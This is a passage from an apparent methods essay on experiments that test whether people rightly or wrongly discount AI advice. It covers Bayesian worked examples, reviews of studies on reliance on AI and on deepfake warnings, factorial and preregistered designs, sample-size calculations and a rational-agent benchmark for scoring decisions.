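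This calculation can go wrong because of how the question is worded. If the experimenter asks how often the system is right when it says "yes", and Eva answers 70%, she has already accounted for late flights being rare, so her final answer should be about 70%. An experimenter who puts her 70% into the formula will expect 37% and wrongly conclude that she is gullible.

A single figure for overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 20% of flights are late. One system correctly classifies 90% of late flights and 65% of punctual ones, and another correctly classifies 30% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Both are right 70% of the time, but a flight that the first system labels late has a 39% chance of being late, compared with 27% for the second. It is safer to ask two questions: of 100 late flights, how many would the system label late, and of 100 punctual flights, how many would it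 wrongly label late? Signal detection analysis also separates these two rates.

The experimenter can classify each response using the reliability belief and the final answer. In the table, everyone starts at 20% and understands the "yes".

| Believed accuracy | Answer this implies | Final answer | If the AI is really right 70% of the time | If it is really right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
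| 70% | 37% | 37% | Informed discounting | Misinformed discounting |
| 90% | 69% | 69% | Too much trust | Informed discounting |
| 90% | 69% | 37% | Two errors that cancel out | Correct belief, too little weight |

The second row counts as discounting because someone who fully accepted a flat "yes" would end at 100%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person in the third row reaches the right answer, but only by luck. An experimenter who looked only at final answers would call her well informed.

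When someone misjudges the AI's reliability and also draws the wrong inference from that judgment, the experimenter can work out how much each error contributes. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, Eva believes it is right 70% of the time, and her final belief is 30%. The AI's real accuracy implies 69%, so she is 39 points too low. The reliability she assumed implies 37%, so misjudging reliability accounts for 32 of those points. The other 7 come from her wrong inference, which left her at 30% instead of 37%.

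The experimenter can also work backwards from Eva's answers to find how accurate she is treating the AI as being. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so Eva's first answer of 20% is odds of 0.25. A final answer of 37% is odds of about 0.59, which is 2.3 times as high. Under Bayes' rule, an AI that is right 70% of the time should raise her odds by this much, since 0.7 / 0.3 is about 2.3. If Eva says the AI is right 90% of the time but moves only this far, she is acting as though it were right 70% of the time. The experimenter should allow for rounding, because many people who work out 37% will answer 35% or 40%.

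If the AI gives a forecast of 80% instead of a "yes", the right response depends on how often its 80% forecasts come true. Suppose 60% of them do, and the system has already used everything Eva knows. She should then move her estimate to 60%, which is a weight of advice of 0.67. If she knows something the system doesn't, she has to combine it with the forecast, and 60% is no longer the correct standard.

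### Good reasons for ignoring a reliable system

Eva's first answer already reflects what she knew about the flight before seeing the advice, so that knowledge causes no difficulty. If she has heard that the plane arrived early, she may start at 5%, and a "yes" from a system that is right 70% of the time should then raise her estimate only to 11%.

Knowledge about the advice itself is harder to allow for. Eva may believe that the system is right 90% of the time but notice that its reply refers to the wrong date. She has good reason to ignore it, yet a comparison based on the 90% would classify her as giving it too little weight. The experimenter should also ask participants how likely the system is to be right *in this case*. Someone who dislikes the advice can say that it is probably wrong this time, so the experimenter should check whether the system is wrong more often in the cases a participant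 doubts than in the others. It will be if her doubts are well founded.

A participant may also check the output's sources before she gives her final answer. If she opens a link and finds that it doesn't support the claim, she has evidence she lacked when she first answered. The experimenter can record which links participants open and ask what they found, to avoid treating someone who checked carefully as stubborn.

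Readers can also treat flaws in a response as evidence that it is unreliable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and they took inconsistencies in its explanations as a sign that it was unreliable. In a subsequent experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with responses from a fictitious model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included clickable sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the effect of contradictions may partly reflect those particular questions.

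A reader has to understand two conflicting statements to notice the contradiction between them. Better comprehension can therefore lead to more discounting. If readers accept a clearer version of an output less often, it may be because they can now see that the argument is bad.

### How close people come to the Bayesian answer

Biswas and colleagues also tested how people revise their beliefs about an AI's reliability as they use it. Each of 240 people in the US did three sets of ten tasks with the same simulated assistant, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about whether a sentence was grammatical, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each task, participants chose to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated again how likely the AI was to be right next time.

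How far a person should revise her belief depends on how firmly she holds it. So before each set, the researchers also asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Suppose someone believes that the AI is right 60% of the time and says that one right answer would raise this to 64%. She is reasoning as if she had already seen nine answers and 60% of them, or 5.4, were right, since one more right answer would make 6.4 out of 10. A wrong answer should lower her belief to 5.4 out of 10, or 54%, and each later answer should change it by less.

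Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far as this calculation required (a slope of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). They learned more slowly from the AI's record than their own hypothetical answers implied. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and imprecision in a predictor tends to pull a slope towards zero. Only 3,430 revisions from 7,200 trials remained after the strictest checks on those answers, but looser checks gave similar slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

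Participants also carried their beliefs from one kind of task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they believed the AI to be at the end of one set, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because a person who has watched a system fail at grammar has learned something about it and can't know that it is much better with pictures. But her low opinion is still wrong for pictures, so any discounting based on it is misinformed, even if it is reasonable. To detect this, an experimenter has to ask about reliability for the task at hand and record which tasks participants did before it.

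Beliefs about an AI's reliability also depend on general trust in automation. Before seeing how the AI performed, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of that trust expected it to be about 8 points more accurate. Participants who believed the AI was 10 points more accurate had about a fifth higher odds of letting it answer, while those who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about a seventh lower odds. Self-confidence can be another good reason to ignore advice, since someone who is right 95% of the time has little use for a system that is right 90% of the time.

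People may underuse a system even when they can see how good it is. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, either by themselves or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time unaided. One group of 30 people could see which systems were good. They avoided the bad ones but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to good ones, and so earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated.

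Risk aversion, which Erlei and colleagues mention as a possible reason, doesn't fit the payments, because a right decision earned the same sum whoever made it and a wrong one earned nothing. Even a very cautious person should prefer a 90% chance of that sum to a 55% chance. Participants may have overestimated their own ability, doubted the information about the systems, or liked deciding for themselves. To find out, a researcher would have to ask participants how often they thought a good system was right and how often they thought they were right themselves.

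Other groups saw only a label for measured accuracy, which some bad systems also had. In one condition, all four good systems and two of the six bad ones had the high-accuracy label, so a labelled system had a four in six chance of being good and an expected accuracy of 65%. The expected accuracy of a system chosen at random was 45%, so a user who knew these proportions should have started delegating once she could see the labels. The labels helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated.

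Some people come closer to the standard. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists combined an AI's advice with their own judgement rationally. In another study, radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but failed to revise their judgements properly when it was uncertain.

Users should adjust their belief about an AI system's reliability from case to case, according to the confidence it states. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. In eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven it was the reverse, and in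 five the AI was moderately confident. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it was reversed.

Participants whose first answer was wrong usually accepted correct advice when the AI was highly confident, and usually rejected it when the AI was only slightly confident. Fregosi and colleagues call such rejection "conservatism bias". But these participants may have understood the label and acted on it, in which case the label was at fault. Whether their discounting was informed depends on what they knew about the labels' accuracy. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels matched whether the advice was correct, so someone who knew this would have ignored the labels. They would still have done well to follow the AI, because people were right only about 26% of the time in a pilot. If human and AI errors are independent and spread evenly over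 the wrong options, then when the two disagree, the AI's answer has about a 48% chance of being right and the participant's about 17%.

The 20-point gain isn't an estimate of what a well-calibrated system would achieve, either. The researchers grouped the puzzles by whether the label turned out to fit, but even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences between puzzles may account for some of the gain.

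### Influence that remains after disbelief

An output can still influence people who say they have dismissed it. The first two experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) test for this effect with a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI. It appeared to show a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some participants first saw a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

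In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who saw the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group, who heard no confession. The confession therefore raised ratings by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 points with it, so more than a third of its effect remained. Without a control group, the warning would have looked nearly completely successful, because 0.62 is not far above the scale's midpoint, "impossible to say". The midpoint is a poor substitute for a control group because people who never hear a confession may still lean one way or the other.

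The effect also appeared among people who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning said this. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of them relied on what Carter said in the video to explain why they thought him guilty. An experimenter who asked only whether the video was fake would have recorded all 52 as unaffected. Clark and Lewandowsky found similar ratings in a third experiment, about a vegan influencer, but it had no control group of this kind, so it is weaker evidence of residual influence.

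Some of this influence may be consistent with what people believed. The 52 seem to have included anyone who leaned towards "fake", even if only to "maybe yes". Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the video is fake. She would be 95% sure that Carter is guilty if it were real, and 20% sure if it were fake, the same as if she had never seen it. She should then put his guilt at 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 35%. The video has raised her belief by 15 points without any mistake on her part. Only a larger increase would conflict with her stated doubts, so the experimenter needs her to state them as a probability.

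The people who called the video fake selected themselves, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways, such as how suspicious they were of officials. The story was also fictional, and participants may have treated the video as a clue that the experimenters wanted them to use. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger replication with a control group that saw no video. In each of its two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Some then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. In both experiments, people who saw a warning were less inclined to think him guilty than people who watched the video without one, but more inclined than the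 control group. In the second, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even combined with the warning, this information removed only about half of the effect the video had when the witness appeared to be a respected doctor and there was no warning.

This warning described the content as "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was reasonable here too. The control group also never learned that anyone had accused the politician. Another group could read that a fake video accuses him, without watching it. Comparing that group with the viewers would show what watching the video adds to the accusation.

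Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers who measure deception by asking how credible a video is can overlook false beliefs and changed attitudes. Petrova's news report *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes research in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake.

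AI labels on written arguments can have no effect on persuasion even when people believe the labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

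This is not residual influence in the same sense, because a reader can judge the reasons for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote them. A confession's value as evidence, however, depends on whether the person really made it. A bare headline is more like a confession, which may be why Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in headlines.

Residual influence may also grow with time. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, readers moved towards the position of distrusted sources over the four weeks after reading. Measuring beliefs only once, right after the output, could miss such a change. Any later measurement also has to include the no-exposure group, since its views may have changed too.

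## How to design an experiment that separates the two

An experimenter who suspects that people misunderstand an output, or wrongly distrust it, can fix one problem at a time and see whether people then act differently. Suppose again that a chatbot advises people to see a doctor and 30% decide to go. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to four groups. The first group sees the original output, and the second sees a plain restatement. The third sees the original output with accurate information on how often the chatbot is right, and the fourth sees the restatement with the same information.

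The table gives invented acceptance rates for four possible worlds. It assumes that nobody would see a doctor without the advice.

| What is happening | As shown | Restated | With accuracy information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to understand | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| They discount on a wrong belief | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| They discount on a correct belief | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
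| Some fail to understand, and others discount on a wrong belief | 30% | 50% | 48% | 80% |

In the last row, 60% of people understand the original output and half of those accept it, so overall acceptance is 30%. Restating the output lets everyone understand it, but only half accept it, so acceptance rises to 50%. The accuracy information raises acceptance among those who understand from 50% to 80%, but 40% of people still don't know what the chatbot advised, so overall acceptance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Separately, the two treatments raise acceptance by 20 and 18 points, a total of 38, but together they raise it by 50. The extra 12 points come from people who needed both.

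The third row is the hardest to interpret, because informed discounting isn't the only possible explanation. Acceptance would also stay at 30% if people knew how reliable the chatbot was but gave it too little weight, or if they ignored the information. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose half the participants overrate the chatbot and 50% of them follow it, while the other half underrate it and 10% follow it. If accurate information brings both halves to 30%, the average doesn't change, even though everyone started with a wrong belief. The experimenter therefore still has to measure comprehension and beliefs about reliability.

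### When a treatment changes more than one thing

The table is based on the assumptions that restating the output changes only what people understand, and that the accuracy information changes only how reliable they think the output is. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that such assumptions often fail because people who learn one fact about a scenario also revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is.

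Plain wording might similarly make a chatbot seem more competent. If users then accepted its outputs more often, it would look as though the wording had fixed a comprehension failure. Plain wording could also make the chatbot seem less competent, if readers take technical terms as a sign of expertise.

Accuracy information can change how people read an output. Someone who learns that the chatbot is right 90% of the time may read its advice more carefully, or take "you should probably see a doctor" as a firmer recommendation. The information can also strengthen a misreading. If a participant thinks the chatbot told her to stay at home, learning that it is reliable gives her another reason to stay. Acceptance could then fall in the first world if some people who misread the advice would have gone to the doctor anyway without the accuracy information.

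To detect such problems, the experimenter can ask participants in all four groups what the chatbot said and how often they think it is right. The restatement should change only their answers about what the chatbot said, and the accuracy information should change only their answers about how often it is right. If the restatement also makes participants think the chatbot is right more often, the plain style may have made it seem more competent, or participants may have understood its reasons for the first time and found them good.

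Outputs that nearly everyone already understands help to separate the effect of style from the effect of better comprehension. Restating "Call an ambulance now" as "You need an ambulance, so phone for one now" can hardly improve comprehension. If the restatement still raises acceptance by 10 points, style has its own effect and may account for a similar share of the gain on harder outputs. Another check is to reword only the parts of an output that nobody misreads. The experimenter should also have competent readers confirm that the original and the restatement have the same reference reading, because a restatement that drops a hedge gives different advice.

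The accuracy information may also fail to change participants' beliefs. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* points out that what matters is often whether people believe the information, rather than whether they received it. Suppose participants think the chatbot is right half the time, read that it is right 90% of the time, and raise their estimate only to 55%. Their acceptance rate will barely move, which looks like the third row of the table, but they are still discounting because of a wrong belief. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews how economists design such information and measure its effect on beliefs.

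Participants who read that a chatbot is right 90% of the time may also guess that the researcher wants them to follow its advice. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the researcher's intent changes results by telling some participants what it was. Across five experimental designs from political science and more than 12,000 participants, revealing the intent did not alter the treatment effects. This is reassuring for online surveys, but none of the designs involved advice from AI systems.

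### An experiment on belief and arithmetic

In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) used a two-by-two design to study people who receive messages that may be lies. They gave 200 people an envelope each, and half the envelopes were empty while the other half contained $5. Full envelopes automatically had the label "This envelope contains $5". People with an empty envelope chose between that label and "This envelope is empty", and earned $3 if the recipient opened the envelope. Of these people, 57% chose to lie.

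The receivers knew that half of the envelopes were full. Each named the lowest price at which she would sell an envelope labelled as containing $5, and a computer then made a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the envelope. Otherwise, she opened it. This procedure gives people a reason to name what the envelope is worth to them. Every full envelope and 57% of the empty ones had this label, so the chance that an envelope with the label was full was 1 / 1.57, or about 64%.

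Knapp and Stelzeneder split the receivers into four groups:

- The baseline group received no help, so a receiver could be wrong about how many senders lied, about what this implied, or about both.
- Another group learned the true share of liars. This corrected a wrong belief about the senders but left receivers to work out the probability themselves.
- A third group had a slider on which they could enter any share of liars and see the resulting probability that the envelope was full. This did the arithmetic but left them to guess the share.
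- The last group had both, and so had nothing left to guess or calculate.

The researchers also had each receiver price a lottery ticket with a 64% chance of winning $5, to find out what she would have charged without either mistake. They counted the gap between her two prices as her error. This method is useful because it accounts for differences in how much people dislike risk, and the main analysis doesn't depend on what they say they believe.

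The average error was 77 cents in the baseline group. It was 18 cents lower among people given the share of liars, 12 cents lower among those given the slider and 16 cents lower among those given both, but all three reductions were small enough to be due to chance. With only about 90 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving both runs from a reduction of about 38 cents, half the baseline error, to an increase of about 6 cents.

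Receivers with both kinds of help still priced the envelope and the ticket about 60 cents apart on average, so much of the measured error probably has nothing to do with lying senders. People often name different prices for the same gamble, and these differences don't cancel out because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap. There was also little error for the information to correct. A receiver who thought that 37% or 77% of senders had lied, 20 points from the truth, would misjudge the envelope's average worth by only 47 or 36 cents. An experimenter should choose a task in which a wrong belief about reliability leads to a larger error in the answer.

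The group that learned the share of liars also priced the lottery ticket 34 cents lower than the baseline group did, although everyone had the same ticket. The difference could be due to chance, but the information may have affected the benchmark as well as the decision, which would make this group's result harder to interpret.

The help seemed to work only for the 159 receivers who correctly answered all three questions on a test of careful reasoning. Having both kinds of help cut their error by 55 cents, while the others didn't improve. Knapp and Stelzeneder call this analysis exploratory. They split the sample in five different ways and had not preregistered the study. They were also surprised that the good reasoners had started with larger errors than the others.

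This design separates two ways discounting can fail to be informed. People can be wrong about how reliable a source is, or they can draw the wrong inference from what they believe about its reliability. Unlike the two-by-two at the start of this section, this design doesn't test comprehension, because "This envelope contains $5" is hard to misread. Adding a tool like the slider to the chatbot experiment would help interpret the ambiguous third row. The tool might raise acceptance among people who know how reliable the chatbot is but give it too little weight, and it should have no effect on people whose discounting is already informed.

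The senders were also people with a motive to lie. Receivers could guess how often senders lied by asking themselves whether they would lie for $3, but most users have no similar way to guess how often a chatbot is wrong about rashes. Accurate information about error rates might therefore change beliefs more in an experiment with an AI system, or less if people find a published accuracy figure harder to believe than a count of senders who lied.

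### When to ask the questions

If participants decide after reporting what the chatbot said, they may reread the output. If they decide first, their decision may affect their report. In this design, rereading partly does what the restatement does, so it makes the restatement look less useful than it is.

Within each of the four groups, a third of participants could make only the decision, a third could answer the comprehension questions before deciding, and a third could answer them afterwards. If 30% of those who only decide go to the doctor, compared with 45% of those who answer the questions first, the questions have changed behaviour. The decision-only participants then give the best estimate of the acceptance rate, and the others show how comprehension and acceptance are related.

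The reliability belief can be measured before the output, but this has a drawback too, because asking how often chatbots are wrong may prompt people to look for mistakes. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off using an experiment in Kenya. The experiment tested whether a politician's speech about land won more support from people who felt that their land rights were insecure. Asking about land rights before the speech might have made everyone think about land, while asking afterwards meant that the speech could affect the answers. The original researchers randomly assigned 375 people to be asked before or after the speech.

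Simple estimates suggested that the speech's effect was 25 to 50 percentage points larger for people with insecure land rights. But Blackwell and colleagues calculated that if asking about land rights after the speech had changed even 7% of people's answers, the data would no longer show that the difference was above zero.

They recommend randomising the order, as in the Kenyan experiment, or asking the question in a survey long enough before the experiment for people to stop thinking about it. They also cite two studies in which the timing of such questions made little difference. In a chatbot experiment, the experimenter could survey participants a week earlier about how often they expect the chatbot to be right. The experimenter would still have to ask again after giving participants any information about the chatbot's accuracy, to see whether they believed it.

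### Why to keep people who fail the comprehension test

Researchers often drop participants who fail a comprehension check, to study only those who understood the material. In an experiment on comprehension failure, this removes the people the experiment is about and makes the remaining groups hard to compare.

Suppose half of readers are careful and half are hasty. Careful readers understand either version of the output, and 40% of them accept it. Hasty readers understand only the restated version, and 80% of them accept that version.

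| | Original output | Restated output |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass the comprehension check | 50% | 100% |
| Acceptance among everyone | 20% | 60% |
| Acceptance among those who pass | 40% | 60% |

Restating the output raises acceptance by 40 points, entirely by helping hasty readers understand it. If the experimenter keeps only readers who passed the comprehension check, the increase is 20 points, even though no reader became more willing to believe the chatbot. The increase appears because the two groups of passing readers differ. Everyone who passed with the original output was careful, while half of those who passed with the restated one were hasty, and hasty readers who understand the output accept it more often than careful ones. Since everyone in the comparison understood the output, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the restatement made the chatbot more believable.

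Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) found that this kind of mistake is common. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, they reviewed 75 articles with experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers dropped participants or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have affected.

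They also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can be. About 1,200 people read a short biography of an American state judge, Allison Eid. Some of them read a version that also said Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This addition reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed Eid close to themselves politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

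The sign changed because the mention of Trump made Eid seem more conservative. People who felt close to her after reading it were therefore more conservative than people who felt close to her without reading it, so the comparison was between different kinds of people. A comprehension check can sort people in the same way. A participant who already thinks her symptom is serious may be more likely to say the chatbot told her to see a doctor, whether or not she read its answer properly.

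Equal pass rates don't solve the problem, because different kinds of people may pass in each group. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, recommend focusing on results that don't require discarding anyone. An experimenter who wants attentive participants can test their attention, or their grasp of the instructions, before assigning them to groups. She should then compare the groups with everyone she assigned to them included. Knapp and Stelzeneder broke this rule when they excluded 35 people for inconsistent choices in a task that came after the treatments, though the treatments are less likely to affect choices about small lotteries than answers to a question about the message itself.

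People can also exclude themselves by leaving the study. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies behaviour and policy, tested whether an AI assistant helped people avoid common errors of judgement. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that 94% of people who had no assistant finished the study. The share was 83% when using the assistant was optional, 70% when people had to send it a message, and 65% when they had to send a message and it replied with questions to make them reflect.

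BIT attributes the dropouts to the extra time and effort. Participants who finished differed from those who left, for example by being younger on average, and BIT calculated that in the worst case some of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse. In the chatbot experiment, the groups without accuracy information could read an equally long irrelevant text, such as one about when the chatbot was released, so that every group has about the same amount to do.

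### True accuracy figures, and outputs of both kinds

The accuracy information given to participants has to be true, or the experimenter will create the mistaken belief she wants to measure. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft blog post, discusses a 2022 study in which researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 70.8% on the training data and 66.5% on the test data. The researchers deliberately overstated it so that participants would rely on the AI's advice, and they chose practice questions to match the higher figure. That may suit a study of how people respond to a strong first impression. But a participant who believes the 85% figure and weighs the advice accordingly will look too trusting, even though the instructions caused the mistaken belief.

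Participants could hardly have discovered the truth from the 15 practice questions, because an AI that gets 12 of 15 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Collins also warns that people who have experienced deception in earlier experiments may stop believing what researchers tell them. Many regular survey participants have taken part in dozens of studies, so they may doubt an accuracy figure even when it is correct.

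An experimenter can also misstate the accuracy by accident. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, but she shows each participant five right answers and five wrong ones so that she can study both equally. The chatbot is right only 50% of the time within the experiment, so telling participants that it is 80% accurate would mislead them. She can avoid this by drawing outputs at random from the set on which she measured the accuracy, or by giving the figure for the outputs that participants will see.

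The experiment needs both true and false outputs, because a treatment that helps people with true outputs may harm them with false ones. If plain wording raises acceptance from 30% to 80% whether or not the advice is right, it also leads more people to follow bad advice. And if every output is false, anything that makes people ignore the AI looks like an improvement.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, show why an experiment should include both good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For some, the advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left them to work out the answer. These changes reduced reliance on bad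 advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too, which a test with only bad advice would have missed. Only the disclaimer helped people rely on the advice more appropriately, and only on the reasoning questions.

A fifth group should see no output, to show how many people would go to the doctor anyway. This group needs the same mix of symptoms as the others, since more people will go unprompted for chest pain than for a cold.

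### How many participants it takes

A large effect of one treatment is fairly easy to detect. In the fourth world, restating the output raises acceptance from 30% to 50%. An experimenter needs about 90 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

To show that the treatments do more together than their separate effects would suggest, she has to estimate the interaction

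(both − restated) − (accuracy information − as shown).

With the rates in the fourth row, this is (80 − 50) − (48 − 30) = 12 points. It is smaller than the effect of restating, and it is also less precise because it combines the random errors of four groups instead of two. The number of people needed per group is about

n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups) / (interaction)²,

where p is each group's acceptance rate and 7.85 comes from the 80% chance and the 5% level. Here the sum is 0.87, so n = 7.85 × 0.87 / 0.12², or about 475 people per group and 1,900 in total. If the interaction is only 6 points, she needs about four times as many.

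A researcher may not need to estimate the interaction between the two treatments. If each treatment has an effect by itself and changes only one stage, then both problems are present. The interaction matters if she wants to claim that neither treatment helps much without the other.

Showing that neither treatment works takes many people. With 90 per group and acceptance rates of 30%, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 13 percentage points either way, so an observed difference of zero is consistent with a worthwhile effect. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 650 people per group. Researchers who run a small experiment are therefore especially likely to mistake a comprehension failure, or a wrong belief about reliability, for informed discounting.

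Showing each participant several outputs adds information, but less than recruiting a new participant for each output would, because one person's answers resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten answers from one person give about as much information as 2.7 answers from different people. Each participant should stay in one group throughout, since someone who has read a plain restatement may understand the chatbot's usual wording better afterwards. The experimenter also needs a range of outputs, because an effect found with only two may depend on something peculiar to those two.

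### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

With several measures and four groups, a researcher can find a story to fit almost any result. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, prevents this only if the plan specifies which results would support which conclusion. For the chatbot experiment, the rules could be:

- Comprehension failure lowers acceptance if restating the output raises it by at least 10 points, the confidence interval excludes zero, and more people correctly report what the chatbot said.
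- Misinformed discounting lowers acceptance if the accuracy information raises it by at least 10 points, the confidence interval excludes zero, and reliability beliefs move towards the true figure.
- Discounting is informed only if the confidence intervals for both treatments lie within 5 points of zero, at least 85% of participants understand the original output, most reliability beliefs are within 10 points of the truth before any information, and people give the output roughly the weight those beliefs imply.
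- The experiment can't attribute the effect of restating to comprehension if restating also changes reliability beliefs by more than 5 points, or raises acceptance of outputs that everyone already understood.

The thresholds are only examples, and an experimenter should choose stricter ones where a mistake would do more harm. The experimenter should also fix the reference reading, the accuracy figure and the grounds for exclusion in the plan before assigning participants. The plan should state that results satisfying none of the rules are inconclusive, so that nobody treats "no significant effect" as evidence that users knew what they were doing.

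## How to analyse the results

Comparing the groups in an experiment shows whether a treatment changed what people did, but not how much the output could have helped them or at what point they lost that help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, measure both by comparing participants with an imaginary person who makes perfect use of the same information. They developed the method for charts, but it suits any output that is relevant to a decision with a known right answer.

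### What an output is worth

Their example is a weather forecast. Each evening, someone decides whether to salt a car park. If she salts and it doesn't freeze, she loses 10 points. If she doesn't salt and it freezes, she loses 100. Otherwise she loses nothing. The expected low is 5°C every night, but the temperature is harder to predict on some nights than on others. Its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often, and the chance of freezing rises with it. Over all nights, that chance averages 7.96%.

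Without the forecast, her best strategy is never to salt, which loses 100 points on 7.96% of nights, for an average score of −7.96. Salting every night would score −9.20 on average. With the forecast, she can decide night by night. If p is the chance of freezing, she loses an average of 100p points by not salting and 10(1 − p) by salting, so she should salt whenever p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Wu and colleagues put the threshold at 10%, which leads to the same decisions.

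| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Best decision | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.62% | Don't salt | −0.62 |
| 3 degrees | 4.78% | Don't salt | −4.78 |
| 4 degrees | 10.56% | Salt | −8.94 |
| 5 degrees | 15.87% | Salt | −8.41 |

The four scores average −5.69, which Wu and colleagues call the rational benchmark. The score without the forecast, −7.96, is the rational baseline. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27 points, which is the scale for measuring losses. A participant who averages −6.83 has gained half of the possible improvement. One who scores below −7.96 would have done better to ignore the forecast, so her score alone is not evidence that she learned anything from it.

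A forecast that gave only the expected low wouldn't help participants here, because the expected low never changes. A participant could understand it perfectly and still score no better than −7.96, so a poor score doesn't always mean that people misread the forecast.

The calculation needs no data, so an experimenter can do it before she recruits anyone. Suppose she pays $1 per decision plus one cent per point. Someone who uses the forecast perfectly earns 94.3 cents on average, and someone who never looks at it can earn 92.0. Many people won't study a forecast for an extra 2.3 cents, so their scores would be little evidence of whether it was clear. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment on displays of bus arrival times. A participant who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time could expect between 90% and 96% of the best possible score.

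### Failing to extract information and failing to use it

After the experiment, the same framework splits participants' shortfall in two. For each response participants gave, the experimenter finds how often it froze on the nights when they gave it. She then replaces the response with the best decision for that frequency and calculates the new average, the calibrated score. The gap between the benchmark and the calibrated score is the *belief loss*, which arises when people respond in the same way to nights that differ. The gap between the calibrated score and the actual score is the *optimisation loss*, which arises when people's responses distinguish the nights but don't make the best use of that distinction.

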